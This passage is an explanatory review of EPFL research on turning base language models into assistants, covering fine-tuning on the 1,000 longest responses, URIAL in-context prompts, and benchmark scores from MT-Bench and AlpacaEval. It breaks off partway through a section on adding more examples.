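# EPFL's research on instruction fine-tuning and in-context alignment baselines

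## How a base model is turned into an assistant with few examples

Hao Zhao, Maksym Andriushchenko, Francesco Croce and Nicolas Flammarion of EPFL's Theory of Machine Learning Lab studied how well a few examples can turn a large language model that has only learned to predict text into an assistant. In *Long Is More for Alignment* (2024), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2024, they trained the model on the 1,000 examples with the longest responses in a larger dataset. In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024), presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, they put examples in the prompt without changing the model. "Alignment" here means getting a model to follow instructions helpfully, and the researchers did not test safety in either paper.

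### Training pairs and prompt examples

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. Developers first pre-train it on a very large body of text to produce a base model. The base model holds a great deal of knowledge, but it is not specifically trained to answer questions. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) observed in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* that a base model may repeat the question, invent further ones, add background, or answer unhelpfully.

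In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) asked two models for three examples of how the Federal Reserve's bond purchases affect daily life. LLaMA-13B, a base model from Meta, gave "increasing the money supply" all three times, with small additions. Vicuna-13B, the same model after further training on conversations, gave interest rates, inflation and employment, and explained each. Yet conventional knowledge tests, such as the multiple-choice exam MMLU, barely distinguish base models from models with this further training.

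An instruct model is a base model trained to follow instructions. The usual first step is instruction fine-tuning (IFT), which uses pairs of instructions and responses. For example, one might pair the instruction "Can you tell me some common types of renewable energy sources?" with a response that lists solar, wind and hydroelectric power and gives a sentence on each. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make each token of the response more probable given the instruction and the tokens before it. After enough pairs, the model also answers instructions that were not in its training data. Many developers add preference training, in which people or another model compare answers and the developer trains the model towards the preferred ones.

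The same pair can also be used without any training. A user writes the renewable-energy question into the prompt under the label "Query" and the response under the label "Answer", then adds a new question with an empty "Answer" below it. Because the model predicts text, it will most likely continue with an answer in the style of the first. This is in-context learning (ICL), and using it to make a base model behave as an assistant is called in-context alignment. The weights don't change, so the effect lasts only while the example is in the prompt. The examples take up room in every request, whereas the computation for fine-tuning is done once.

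### Choosing fewer examples

In early 2023 a typical open dataset for fine-tuning was Stanford University's Alpaca, which had 52,002 instruction-response pairs with responses generated by OpenAI's text-davinci-003. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) used only 1,000 examples. They took 400 answers from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 200 articles from wikiHow, and 150 stories and poems from a Reddit writing forum. They wrote 200 more examples themselves and adapted 50 from an existing dataset.

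The LIMA team wanted varied questions answered in one uniform style, that of a helpful assistant. They kept only Stack Exchange answers with a score of at least 10 and discarded any that used the first person or referred to other answers. They also discarded Stack Exchange answers shorter than 1,200 characters, so LIMA's data are long as well as carefully chosen. The difference in length between LIMA's and Alpaca's examples was one of the observations that led Zhao and colleagues to try selecting examples by length alone.

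Picking examples by hand is slow, so in *AlpaGasus*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) used GPT-3.5-Turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT, to rate the accuracy of every Alpaca response from 0 to 5. They kept the 9,229 examples that scored at least 4.5, less than a fifth of the original dataset, and trained on them with Alpaca's own script and settings, so only the data differed. Three human raters compared the resulting 13-billion-parameter model with one trained on the full dataset, using 160 prompts. The filtered version won on 63, lost on 33 and tied on 64. It also did better than a model trained on 9,000 randomly chosen Alpaca examples, which rules out the smaller size of the dataset as the cause of the improvement.

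The two projects' findings differ somewhat on whether more data helps. Zhou and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on growing samples of filtered Stack Exchange answers and saw no improvement in ChatGPT's grades, even with 16 times as much data. Removing the filters lowered the grade by half a point on a six-point scale. Chen and colleagues found that all 9,000 of their selected examples worked better than a random 3,000 or 6,000 of them, and that it took about 6,000 to match the full Alpaca set. The number of examples needed may therefore depend on where they come from. Zhou's method also requires human labour, and Chen's requires access to a proprietary model. The EPFL baseline needs neither, and according to LLM judges (language models that score or compare answers) it usually did better than both.

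### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis to explain why 1,000 examples might be enough. It holds that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment teaches it which formats to use with people. If this is right, the model only has to learn a style of answering, which should take few examples.

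Their main evidence was a comparison by crowd workers on 300 prompts. LIMA, a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained on the 1,000 examples, did better than the same base model trained on Alpaca's 52,000. Its answers were as good as GPT-4's or better in 43% of cases, but that figure includes ties. As the forum critique *MetaAI: less is less for alignment* points out, LIMA won 18% of the comparisons with GPT-4 and lost 57%. LIMA could also hold a conversation without having seen one in training, though not well. It failed on 15 of 42 turns, but on only 1 of 46 after the team added 30 sample dialogues to the training data. The team took this as a sign that the model already had the ability. It also shows how much a few examples of the right kind can matter, which is important for the EPFL group's later measurements of second turns.

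The weakness of LIMA's evidence is that people were judging answers to open-ended prompts, where style can count for a lot. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) used questions with right and wrong answers instead. They fine-tuned one copy of the base model Llama-3-8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 examples from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. On new GSM8K problems, the LIMA copy got 14.7% right and the mathematics copy 46.5%. But when GPT-4o compared the two sets of answers using LIMA's instructions for judges, it preferred the LIMA copy's answers in 84.4% of cases and the mathematics copy's in 0.24%.

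This is a serious objection to using preference scores as evidence of ability, although the judge, GPT-4o, did favour the more accurate model on questions that require several steps of fact-finding. Raghavendra and colleagues also sorted the errors by type and found that formatting errors had mostly stopped falling after 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling as the data grew. So the hypothesis describes style fairly well, but it explains much less well everything that fine-tuning can do.

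One problem with the superficial alignment hypothesis is that it lacked a precise definition. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) defines the complexity of a task as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on it. The hypothesis then becomes the claim that access to a pre-trained model makes that program far shorter. In the experiments, programs of a few kilobytes could adapt pre-trained models to do well at mathematical reasoning, translation and instruction following. But getting strong performance from a base model often took megabytes or even gigabytes, and post-training reduced this to less than a kilobyte. On this reading, post-training shortens the program needed to use abilities that pre-training already made accessible.

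### From token choices to a prompt

Lin and colleagues looked for more direct evidence by comparing a base model with its instruct version. They had the instruct model, Llama-2-7B-chat, answer 1,000 queries, always choosing its most probable token. Then, at every position in each answer, they gave the base model the query and the answer up to that point, and checked how highly the base model ranked the instruct model's next token.

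The base model ranked the assistant model's chosen token first in 77.7% of positions and among the top three in 92.2%. The remaining "shifted" positions mostly held stylistic tokens such as "Thank", "However" and "Here", along with words of refusal and caution. The two models' predictions mostly matched for words that carried facts. They differed most at the start of an answer and less as it went on. Two other pairs of 7-billion-parameter models gave similar results.

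These percentages do not show what the base model would write by itself, because at each position it continues a text that the instruct model began. Some tokens also matter more than others, since one "cannot" near the beginning can turn an answer into a refusal. Still, the pattern suggests that if a base model mainly lacks the right opening and manner, a prompt might provide them. Lin and colleagues noted that a base model could answer fluently once its reply began with "Thank you for asking! The".

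They used this to build URIAL, a fixed prompt with a set of rules and three question-answer examples in the style of an assistant. On their own test set, it matched or beat some instruct models. They thought that coding, mathematics and interactive agents might still need fine-tuning. The second EPFL paper tests URIAL on more base models and on a more widely used benchmark.

### Reading the scores

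Most of the results in both papers come from LLM judges. A judge can pick the better of two answers or grade a single answer on a scale. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4's verdicts agreed with people's more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. But when they gave GPT-4 two very similar answers and then swapped their order, its verdict stayed the same in only 65% of cases. In a test on mathematics questions, it accepted wrong answers 14 times out of 20, and 3 times out of 20 when it had a reference solution. Judges can also have a length bias, a preference for longer answers whatever their quality, although *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that some recent judges tend to prefer shorter ones.

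MT-Bench, which Zheng and colleagues introduced, has 80 two-turn questions, ten in each of eight categories that include writing, coding and reasoning. In one question, the model writes a travel blog post about Hawaii, then rewrites it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. The second turn tests whether a model can work with what it has already written. A judge, normally GPT-4, grades each answer from 1 to 10, and papers report the average for each turn and overall. The second EPFL paper lists overall scores of 6.53 for the instruct version of Llama-2-7B, 7.86 for the instruct version of Llama-3-8B and 8.99 for GPT-4 as of March 2023. Small gaps deserve caution because there are so few questions. A difference of 0.25 on the first turn amounts to 20 points spread over 80 answers.

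AlpacaEval 2.0 compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with GPT-4-Turbo's answers to the same instructions. GPT-4-Turbo is also the judge. For each pair, it gives a probability that the tested model's answer is better, and the win rate is the average of these probabilities. A win rate of 50% means parity with GPT-4-Turbo.

Long answers could push this number up, so Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, devised a correction. They fit a statistical model that predicts the judge's preference:

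P(win) = logistic(θ + φ · tanh(Δ/σ) + ψ · γ)

Here θ is the tested model's general strength against the baseline, Δ is the difference in length between the two answers, and σ is the standard deviation of that difference. The instruction's difficulty is γ, while φ and ψ set how much length and difficulty count for the tested model. The tanh function levels off, so each further increase in length matters less than the last. Dubois and colleagues calculate the length-controlled win rate by setting Δ to zero and averaging the predictions over all the instructions. The result estimates how the model would have fared had its answers been as long as the baseline's.

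| Model | Win rate (%) | Length-controlled win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo (the baseline) | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 18.3 | 23.7 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 15.8 | 30.2 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 9.2 | 19.3 |
| Alpaca-7B | 2.6 | 5.9 |

The correction can reverse the order of two models, as it does here for GPT-4 and Mixtral, an open model from the French company Mistral. It also raised the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on anonymous answers, from 0.94 to 0.98. Scores from the two columns are not interchangeable. A plain win rate below 10% was not unusual for a 7-billion-parameter model at the time.

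The models in both papers date from 2023 and 2024. The first paper uses Llama-2 (7B and 13B) and Mistral-7B, and the second uses models from Llama-2 to Llama-3.1, as well as the base version of GPT-4. Current models are far stronger, so the absolute scores are mainly of historical interest. Comparisons between methods applied to the same base model are more useful.

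## Fine-tuning on the 1,000 longest responses

Zhao and colleagues selected training pairs only by the length of the response. They counted the tokens in every response in an existing dataset and kept the 1,000 pairs with the longest responses. They chose 1,000 to match the size of LIMA and to see how much such a small dataset could improve a base model. They applied the rule to Alpaca and to Evol-Instruct, a dataset of 70,000 pairs for which ChatGPT made Alpaca's instructions more complex and then answered them.

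Selecting by length picks quite different pairs than selecting by quality rating. Most of Alpaca's 1,000 longest responses score 3.5 in the AlpaGasus ratings, below the cut-off of 4.5, and hardly any are among the 1,000 highest-rated pairs.

### Running the baseline

Training is ordinary instruction fine-tuning, except that the model goes through the small dataset many times. For Llama-2-7B, Zhao and colleagues made 15 passes (epochs) over the 1,000 pairs and updated the weights after every 128 examples:

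1,000 × 15 / 128 ≈ 117 updates

They also trained the same base model on the whole of Alpaca for three epochs:

52,002 × 3 / 128 ≈ 1,219 updates

| Setting for Llama-2-7B | Longest-1k | Full Alpaca |
|---|---|---|
| Epochs | 15 | 3 |
| Batch size | 128 | 128 |
| Updates | about 117 | about 1,219 |
| Learning rate (size of each update) | 0.00001, falling linearly | 0.00002, falling along a cosine curve |
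| Weight decay (a pull of the weights towards zero) | 0.1 | 0 |
| Context window | 2,048 tokens | 512 tokens |

Longest-1k thus needs about a tenth as many updates. Llama-2-13B uses the same settings, while Mistral-7B needs one-fifth the learning rate. Each run used four A100 GPUs.

The difference in context window complicates the comparison with full Alpaca. The model trained on the full dataset had a 512-token window, so training ignored anything in an example beyond that point. Most Alpaca responses are short enough to fit, but the model may have missed the ends of the responses that make up longest-1k. The learning rate, weight decay and number of epochs also differ, so a win over full Alpaca cannot be attributed to the choice of examples alone. The comparisons with LIMA and with the 1,000 highest-rated AlpaGasus examples are cleaner, because those datasets are the same size as longest-1k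 and the researchers used the same training settings.

### Scores against the other datasets

The main test used 1,030 instructions from five test sets. GPT-4 graded both answers in each pair from 1 to 10, once in each order. Llama-2-7B fine-tuned on the 1,000 longest Alpaca responses won 46.3% of its comparisons with the version fine-tuned on LIMA, lost 28.3%, and tied the rest. It also beat the versions fine-tuned on full Alpaca and on the 1,000 best AlpaGasus examples on all five test sets. Grading by Google's PaLM-2 gave the same overall result.

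Cutting AlpaGasus from about 9,000 examples to 1,000 might have put it at a disadvantage, so Zhao and colleagues also compared a model fine-tuned on the full AlpaGasus selection with one fine-tuned on Alpaca's 9,000 longest pairs. GPT-4 again preferred the responses of the model trained on the longest pairs on every test set.

Results for the other base models are more mixed. The AlpacaEval 2.0 figures below are plain win rates. The last two rows involve additional steps, explained in the next part of this section.

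| Training data | AlpacaEval, Llama-2-7B (%) | AlpacaEval, Mistral-7B (%) | AlpacaEval, Llama-2-13B (%) | MT-Bench, Llama-2-7B | MT-Bench, Mistral-7B | MT-Bench, Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Alpaca | 2.74 | 3.42 | 3.90 | 3.74 | 5.35 | 5.40 |
| AlpaGasus, best 1,000 | 2.69 | 4.91 | 4.87 | 3.63 | 6.06 | 4.70 |
| LIMA | 2.74 | 6.76 | 5.64 | 3.95 | 6.18 | 5.18 |
| Longest-1k | 3.16 | 7.13 | 4.80 | 3.96 | 5.80 | 5.32 |
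| Longest-1k, refined | 6.00 | 11.74 | 8.44 | 4.18 | 6.00 | 6.09 |
| Longest-1k, refined, with NEFTune | 7.88 | 11.94 | 8.76 | 4.28 | 6.18 | 5.98 |

On Llama-2-13B, LIMA scores higher than longest-1k on AlpacaEval, and both judges also preferred LIMA in direct comparisons. On MT-Bench with Mistral-7B, longest-1k scores lower than both LIMA and AlpaGasus. Some of its leads are very small, such as its 0.42-point lead over LIMA on AlpacaEval with Llama-2-7B, which amounts to between three and four answers out of 805.

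Results on Evol-Instruct are also mixed. In direct comparisons between fine-tuned Llama-2-7B models, GPT-4 slightly preferred the one trained on the 1,000 longest pairs to the one trained on the 1,000 pairs that GPT-3.5-Turbo rated highest. On AlpacaEval, the highest-rated pairs did better, scoring 4.32% against 4.09% for the longest. Random selection also came close. With PaLM-2 as the judge, the longest pairs won 39.7% of comparisons with 1,000 random pairs and lost 31.2%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that other selection methods also find good examples in Evol-Instruct because it is a better dataset.

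Longest-1k usually matches or beats datasets that cost much more to make. Zhao and colleagues write in their abstract that the longest pairs "can consistently outperform" LIMA and AlpaGasus according to the two judges, which is accurate for Llama-2-7B and Alpaca but too strong for the results as a whole. Of the four unrefined datasets in the table, longest-1k comes first in three of the six columns, and in one of those its lead is 0.01.

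### Rewriting the responses and adding noise

A long response can still be badly organised or poorly written, so Zhao and colleagues had GPT-3.5-Turbo rewrite each of the 1,000 responses. They prompted the model to act as a "picky" checker and explain why the answer is not good, considering its helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, level of detail and structure. In the same prompt, they asked for a better answer with the same content and suggested changes such as adding bullet points or adjusting the detail. They then replaced the old answers in the training data with the new ones, a step they call "refinement via introspection".

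Refinement nearly doubled the AlpacaEval win rate for Llama-2-7B, from 3.16% to 6.00%. That is higher than the 4.96% for Llama-2-7B-Chat, which Meta trained on 27,000 instruction pairs and about three million human preferences. In direct comparisons across the three base models, models fine-tuned on the refined dataset beat those fine-tuned on LIMA 59.9% of the time on average and lost 20.2%. Refinement also reversed LIMA's lead on Llama-2-13B.

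Most of this improvement seems to come from rewriting Alpaca's responses with a newer model, so it isn't evidence for choosing by length. Reflection-tuning, which had ChatGPT rewrite all of Alpaca rather than 1,000 pairs, scored 5.93% with the same base model, compared with 2.74% for full Alpaca without rewriting. Choosing the longest pairs makes it possible to get the same result with about a fiftieth of the rewriting. Unlike the plain baseline, the refined version depends on proprietary models.

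Refinement helped less with Evol-Instruct, where the score rose from 4.09% to 5.12%. Zhao and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5-Turbo had trouble with responses that ran to thousands of tokens.

The last addition is NEFTune, a training method that Neel Jain and colleagues introduced in 2023. A language model first turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding. NEFTune adds a little random noise to these numbers during training:

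noisy embedding = embedding + (α / √(L · d)) · u

Here L is the number of tokens in the example, d is the number of values in each embedding, and every entry of u is a random number between −1 and 1. α controls the strength of the noise, and Zhao and colleagues set it to 5 for Llama-2-7B and 3 for the two other models. The noise is meant to make it harder for the model to memorise the exact wording of its training data.

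Adding NEFTune noise raised the refined Llama-2-7B model's AlpacaEval score from 6.00% to 7.88%, second among Llama-2-7B-based models on the leaderboard at the time. The leader, Tulu-2-DPO-7B, scored 8.20% after training on 326,000 instruction pairs and 64,000 preferences. But NEFTune added only 0.20 points for Mistral-7B and 0.32 for Llama-2-13B, and it lowered Llama-2-13B's MT-Bench score.

### Why long responses might help

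Zhao and colleagues offer several reasons why long responses might make good training data. Long responses usually contain more information. The model also needs more training before it assigns them a high probability, so it may have to learn a way of answering instead of memorising answers. Long responses may also teach the model to stay on topic over a long text.

To test the idea about fitting, the researchers trained Llama-2-7B separately on the 1,000 longest, the 1,000 shortest and 1,000 random pairs. They tracked the training loss, which is higher when the model gives the correct tokens lower probability, and divided it by its starting value to compare the three runs. On both Alpaca and Evol-Instruct, the loss fell most slowly for the longest pairs. They then compared the finished models, adding a third dataset, OpenHermes-2.5, which has about a million pairs from many sources. PaLM-2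 was the judge for the win rates.

| Source dataset | Longest against shortest: wins / losses (%) | Longest against random: wins / losses (%) | MT-Bench: shortest / random / longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 97.0 / 0.4 | 72.1 / 9.9 | 1.78 / 3.74 / 3.96 |
| Evol-Instruct | 93.4 / 1.7 | 39.7 / 31.2 | 2.34 / 4.03 / 4.27 |
| OpenHermes-2.5 | 95.9 / 0.6 | 84.3 / 5.3 | 1.46 / 4.06 / 4.18 |

The shortest responses clearly make poor training data. Many are probably just a word or a phrase, and a model that learns to answer this way does badly on open-ended questions. The advantage of the longest responses over random pairs is less clear. It is large in two of the direct comparisons but only 0.12 to 0.24 points on MT-Bench. Training on 1,000 random Alpaca pairs also gave the same MT-Bench score as training on all 52,002, so much of what longest-1k achieves with so little data may not depend on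 length.

The loss curves are consistent with the researchers' explanation but do not prove it, because a response full of errors or random characters would also be hard to fit, yet would make poor training data. Their evidence on long texts is even weaker. When they tested the models on summarising government reports, television scripts and meetings, longest-1k came first on only one of the three tasks, by a small margin. Length cannot be the whole explanation, since LIMA's examples are on average more than twice as long as those in longest-1k. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know which properties of the data matter most.

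Variety does seem to matter. OpenHermes-2.5 records the source of each pair, so the researchers could take the longest pairs from each source instead of from the whole pool. This raised the MT-Bench score from 4.18 to 4.31 for Llama-2-7B and from 6.83 to 6.97 for Mistral-7B. Mistral-7B's new score is not far from the 7.22 it reached with all one million pairs.

Yang, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-driven Data Selection for Language Model Tuning through Sparse Autoencoder*, looked for a way to measure how much a response contains. A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks down a language model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one recognisable concept. The researchers trained one with 131,072 features on the activity of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and ran it on text from Alpaca. Text length and the number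 of features activated had a correlation of 0.92.

Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that longer responses contain more to learn from. However, some of the correlation is nearly automatic, because each additional token can activate a new feature. The correlation also doesn't show that a model learns more from a text with more features.

Some evidence goes against the idea that harder responses make better training data. In *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit*, Zhang, Dai and Peng (2025) collected several responses to each instruction and kept the one to which the base model already gave the highest probability. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 35.9 across their tests after training on these responses, compared with 32.8 after training on a random response to each instruction. Training loss was lower throughout for the selected responses, so here the easier responses to fit made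 better data. This is compatible with the finding on long responses, because Zhang and colleagues chose between answers to the same instruction, whereas selecting by length also changes which instructions the model sees. Together, though, the findings make it hard to believe that difficulty is useful in itself.

### Length as a rule in later studies

Researchers proposing new data-selection methods now often include the longest responses as a baseline. Jia, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting LLM via Learning from Data Iteratively and Selectively*, credit this baseline to both Zhao and colleagues and a 2024 paper by Ming Shen. Their method, IterIT, scores difficulty by comparing how improbable a response is with and without its instruction. It combines this score with a measure of varied wording and selects examples again before each epoch. Fu, Hamman and Dutta (2025), in *T-SHIRT*, refine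 the same difficulty score by counting only the tokens that the instruction affects most. They also prefer examples whose score stays high when they add a little noise.

Both groups kept 5% of each dataset, about 2,600 pairs for Alpaca, and trained for three epochs. In the table below, Alpaca-GPT-4 pairs Alpaca's instructions with GPT-4's responses. The IterIT rows average scores from seven tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding, and the T-SHIRT rows average scores from eight tests, two of which use LLM judges.

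| New method | Base model | Source dataset | Full data | Random | Longest | New method's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IterIT | Llama-3-8B | Alpaca | 47.4 | not tested | 57.8 | 58.7 |
| IterIT | Llama-3-8B | Alpaca-GPT-4 | 53.6 | not tested | 60.0 | 62.2 |
| IterIT | Qwen-2.5-7B | Alpaca | 65.2 | not tested | 66.5 | 66.4 |
| IterIT | Qwen-2.5-7B | Alpaca-GPT-4 | 69.0 | not tested | 68.7 | 69.0 |
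| T-SHIRT | Llama-3.1-8B | Alpaca-GPT-4 | 42.2 | 43.0 | 46.8 | 47.7 |
| T-SHIRT | Qwen-2.5-7B | Alpaca-GPT-4 | 52.5 | 49.7 | 56.9 | 57.6 |

The rule does well here for a method that takes almost no computing time, whereas T-SHIRT took about 40 minutes to choose its examples. In Fu and colleagues' tests, the length rule also beat two methods that rely on ratings from OpenAI's models, and it had the highest length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 for both base models. Its advantage was much smaller in Jia and colleagues' tests of Qwen-2.5-7B, an Alibaba model that scored well whichever data they used.

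The GSM8K mathematics test accounts for most of the rule's average advantage over random selection, about 90% on Qwen and about two thirds on Llama. Fu and colleagues' Qwen model scored 33.1% on GSM8K after training on random pairs and 84.6% after training on the longest. Training on long responses may preserve a model's ability to solve problems step by step, which training on short answers would weaken, but neither group tested this.

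Yang and colleagues' results are less favourable. They used IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as using a keyword at least three times. Llama-2-13B fine-tuned on the 1,000 longest Alpaca responses met every requirement in 19.4% of prompts. The best of their own selection methods, which adds an example only if it activates features that the examples already chosen do not, reached 26.8%. Fine-tuning on all of Alpaca reached 36.2%, so the small datasets were clearly worse on this benchmark.

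The length rule also gained little from more data in their tests. Its score rose to 21.8% with 3,000 examples and 22.0% with 5,000. The 5,000-example result is hard to interpret because the researchers cut training from 15 epochs to 5, so the model had fewer updates than with 3,000 examples. But the number of epochs was the same for 1,000 and 3,000 examples, and over that range the score for choosing the longest *instructions* rose from 18.3% to 30.3%. The length rule may therefore work best at about 1,000 examples, the size for which Zhao and colleagues proposed it.

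Diddee and Ippolito (2024), in *Chasing Random*, compared selection by length with random selection. They fine-tuned the original LLaMA-7B on selections of 1,000 to 10,000 examples from four source datasets. On length-controlled AlpacaEval, selection by length did not consistently beat random selection. The only method that did was DEITA, which trains a model to rate examples and leaves out those too similar to ones already chosen.

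This result is reasonable evidence that the rule's success depends on the dataset, and it is consistent with the narrow win over random pairs on Evol-Instruct. However, Diddee and Ippolito did not test the original recipe. They trained for three epochs, which for 1,000 examples means about 23 updates instead of the original's 117, and used a 512-token window, which may have cut off the ends of the longest responses.

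Two other studies bear on length only indirectly. In *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested methods for selecting 10,000 examples from pools of 200,000 and 5.8 million. None of the methods uses length, and several did worse than random selection. One was the difficulty score that IterIT and T-SHIRT build on, which had done about as well as length in Fu and colleagues' tests. It averaged 38.7 with the smaller pool and 35.8 with the larger one, against 42.2 and 41.1 for a random selection balanced across sources. In *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026) studied methods that look for examples similar to a particular task, and found that random subsets often did as well, especially when the selection was large. A good result on Alpaca's 52,002 pairs therefore does not guarantee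 that the length rule would work on a pool of millions.

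## Putting the examples in the prompt instead of training on them

Longest-1k takes only 1,000 examples, but it requires access to the model's weights and several GPUs. In their second paper, Zhao and colleagues studied how well a base model can follow instructions without further training. They started with URIAL, the fixed prompt that Lin and colleagues designed, and tried to improve it.

### The URIAL prompt

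The version that Zhao and colleagues tested begins with a short set of rules. These introduce the text as a list of conversations between a human and an AI assistant. They also list the assistant's tasks, such as reasoning, creative writing and coding, and ask for well-structured, comprehensive responses. Three examples follow:

- a question about common types of renewable energy
- a school mathematics problem about how many clips Natalia sold in April and May
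- a question about how to deep-fry a turkey

All three answers open with a greeting and an offer of help, continue with a numbered list, and end with a friendly remark or a safety reminder. Even the answer to the mathematics problem has three numbered steps, though the problem needs only one multiplication or division and one addition. The user's question comes after these examples.

The default prompt in Lin and colleagues' paper shares only the renewable-energy question. In one of its other two examples, the user asks how a detective can get a confession lawfully. In the other, the user asks how to torture a friend who stole money, and the assistant declines to answer but offers other advice. The prompt's rules also cover safety. AI2, the institute behind URIAL, now recommends two versions in its code repository, one without refusals and one that is safer.

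Lin and colleagues found that the style of the examples mattered more than their similarity to the user's question. Llama-2-7B scored 3.32 out of 5 for helpfulness with three plain examples. It scored 3.98 with examples picked from a collection of 800,000 for their similarity to each question, and 4.22 with URIAL's three fixed examples.

### Scores against instruct models

Mistral-7B with URIAL averaged 4.63 out of 5 on Lin and colleagues' own test set, while its instruct version averaged 4.44. Only 8% of those questions came from MT-Bench, so Zhao and colleagues compared nine base models with URIAL to their instruct versions on all of MT-Bench. They took many of the URIAL scores from AI2's repository. The table shows six of the nine models.

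| Base model | URIAL, first turn | Instruct, first turn | URIAL, second turn | Instruct, second turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.2 | 6.99 | 8.06 | 5.55 | 7.21 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.95 | 8.27 | 5.31 | 7.73 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4-Base | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

URIAL scores higher on the first turn only with Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B-v0.1, by 0.24 and 0.18 points. Lin and colleagues used both models in their original tests, and Zhao and colleagues suspect that the examples suit some base models better than others. On the second turn, URIAL scores lower with every model, by as much as 3.99 points with GPT-4-Base.

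Lin and colleagues had concluded that fine-tuning may matter less when the base model is strong, but these results suggest the opposite. With URIAL, Llama-3-70B averages 6.40 over the two turns, while the older Llama-2-70B averages 7.11. Yet the instruct version of Llama-3-70B is much better than that of Llama-2-70B.

The weakness extends beyond mathematics and coding, where Lin and colleagues expected fine-tuning to remain necessary. GPT-4-Base with URIAL scored 5.98 on mathematics, fairly close to GPT-4's 6.80, but only 5.93 on the humanities, where GPT-4 scored 9.95. The categories are small, and the figures include the second turn, which probably explains part of the difference.

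### What the model takes from the examples

To find out which parts of the prompt matter, Zhao and colleagues tried every combination of the three examples on Mistral-7B-v0.2, with and without the rules. The rules made little difference. Adding examples raised the first-turn score and lowered the second-turn score. In *How Far Can In-Context Alignment Go?*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) tested the format, the general instructions and the examples separately, and also found that the examples mattered most.

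Zhao and colleagues then mismatched the questions and answers in the examples. They did this with URIAL's three examples and with a set of six, which added three found by the search described below. In the "shifted" prompts, each question has the answer to a neighbouring question. In the random prompts, each question has an answer to a different question, either from the same category (such as coding) or from another one. The scores are for the first turn of MT-Bench.

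| Examples in the prompt | Mistral-7B-v0.2, three | Llama-3.1-8B, three | Mistral-7B-v0.2, six | Llama-3.1-8B, six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct pairs | 6.99 | 6.95 | 7.43 | 7.81 |
| Answers only | 6.94 | 6.83 | 7.02 | 6.98 |
| Questions only | 5.90 | 4.48 | 5.53 | 5.10 |
| Shifted answers | 5.04 | 5.69 | 5.59 | 2.13 |
| Random answers, same category | 6.24 | 6.26 | 4.63 | 5.49 |
| Random answers, other categories | 4.13 | 3.73 | 1.50 | 4.36 |

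Three answers without their questions work almost as well as the full pairs, so the model can pick up much of what it needs from the answers alone. But most prompts that pair questions with mismatched answers score below the base model with no examples, which gets 6.52 for Mistral and 6.25 for Llama with the same decoding settings. A likely reason is that a base model continues the pattern in its prompt, and the pattern in these prompts is to reply without answering the question.

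Answers from the same category usually do less harm than answers from other categories, which suggests that the model also uses the answers' style. The ranking is not entirely consistent, though. Llama-3.1-8B does worst with six shifted answers, falling to 2.13 on a scale that starts at 1, even though every correct answer is still somewhere in the prompt.

Earlier work on simpler tasks had given a very different result. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) put 16 examples in the prompt for tasks such as judging whether a text is positive or negative, then replaced the correct labels with random ones. Across 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, this lowered most models' scores by 0 to 5 percentage points. The examples helped mainly by showing the possible labels, the kind of text to expect and the format. An example wrongly labeled "positive"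 still shows all of this, because "positive" is one of the allowed answers. Open-ended instruction following has no short list of answers, and the example answer has to show what a relevant response looks like.

In *RIDE*, Hua, Qu and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of style more directly. They had a base model answer questions with and without a given example in the prompt, and used an LLM judge to score the difference on six qualities, including helpfulness, depth and safety. They then had GPT-4o rewrite 20 of the most useful examples to be longer, warmer and organised into an introduction, a list of steps and a summary. This increased the examples' average benefit from 0.18 to 1.02 points. Rewriting randomly chosen examples worked less well, so content also mattered. The judge may also score long, friendly answers higher even when they are no better, which would overstate the effect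 of style for users.

### Adding more examples

If three examples help, thirty might help more. Zhao and colleagues took extra examples from SkillMix, a dataset of 4,000 question-and-answer pairs. Its developers had GPT-4-Turbo list skills useful for following instructions, then write pairs that each combine two randomly chosen skills. One question is a request for help planning a digital literacy course for older people.

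Zhao and colleagues tested up to 50 random SkillMix examples on Mistral-7B-v0.2 and up to 250 on Llama-3.1-8B, drawing five different sets at each size. The first-turn score rose over the first 10 to 20 examples and levelled off by about 30. With more than 100, Llama-3.1-8B became slightly worse. The length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 follow a similar pattern:

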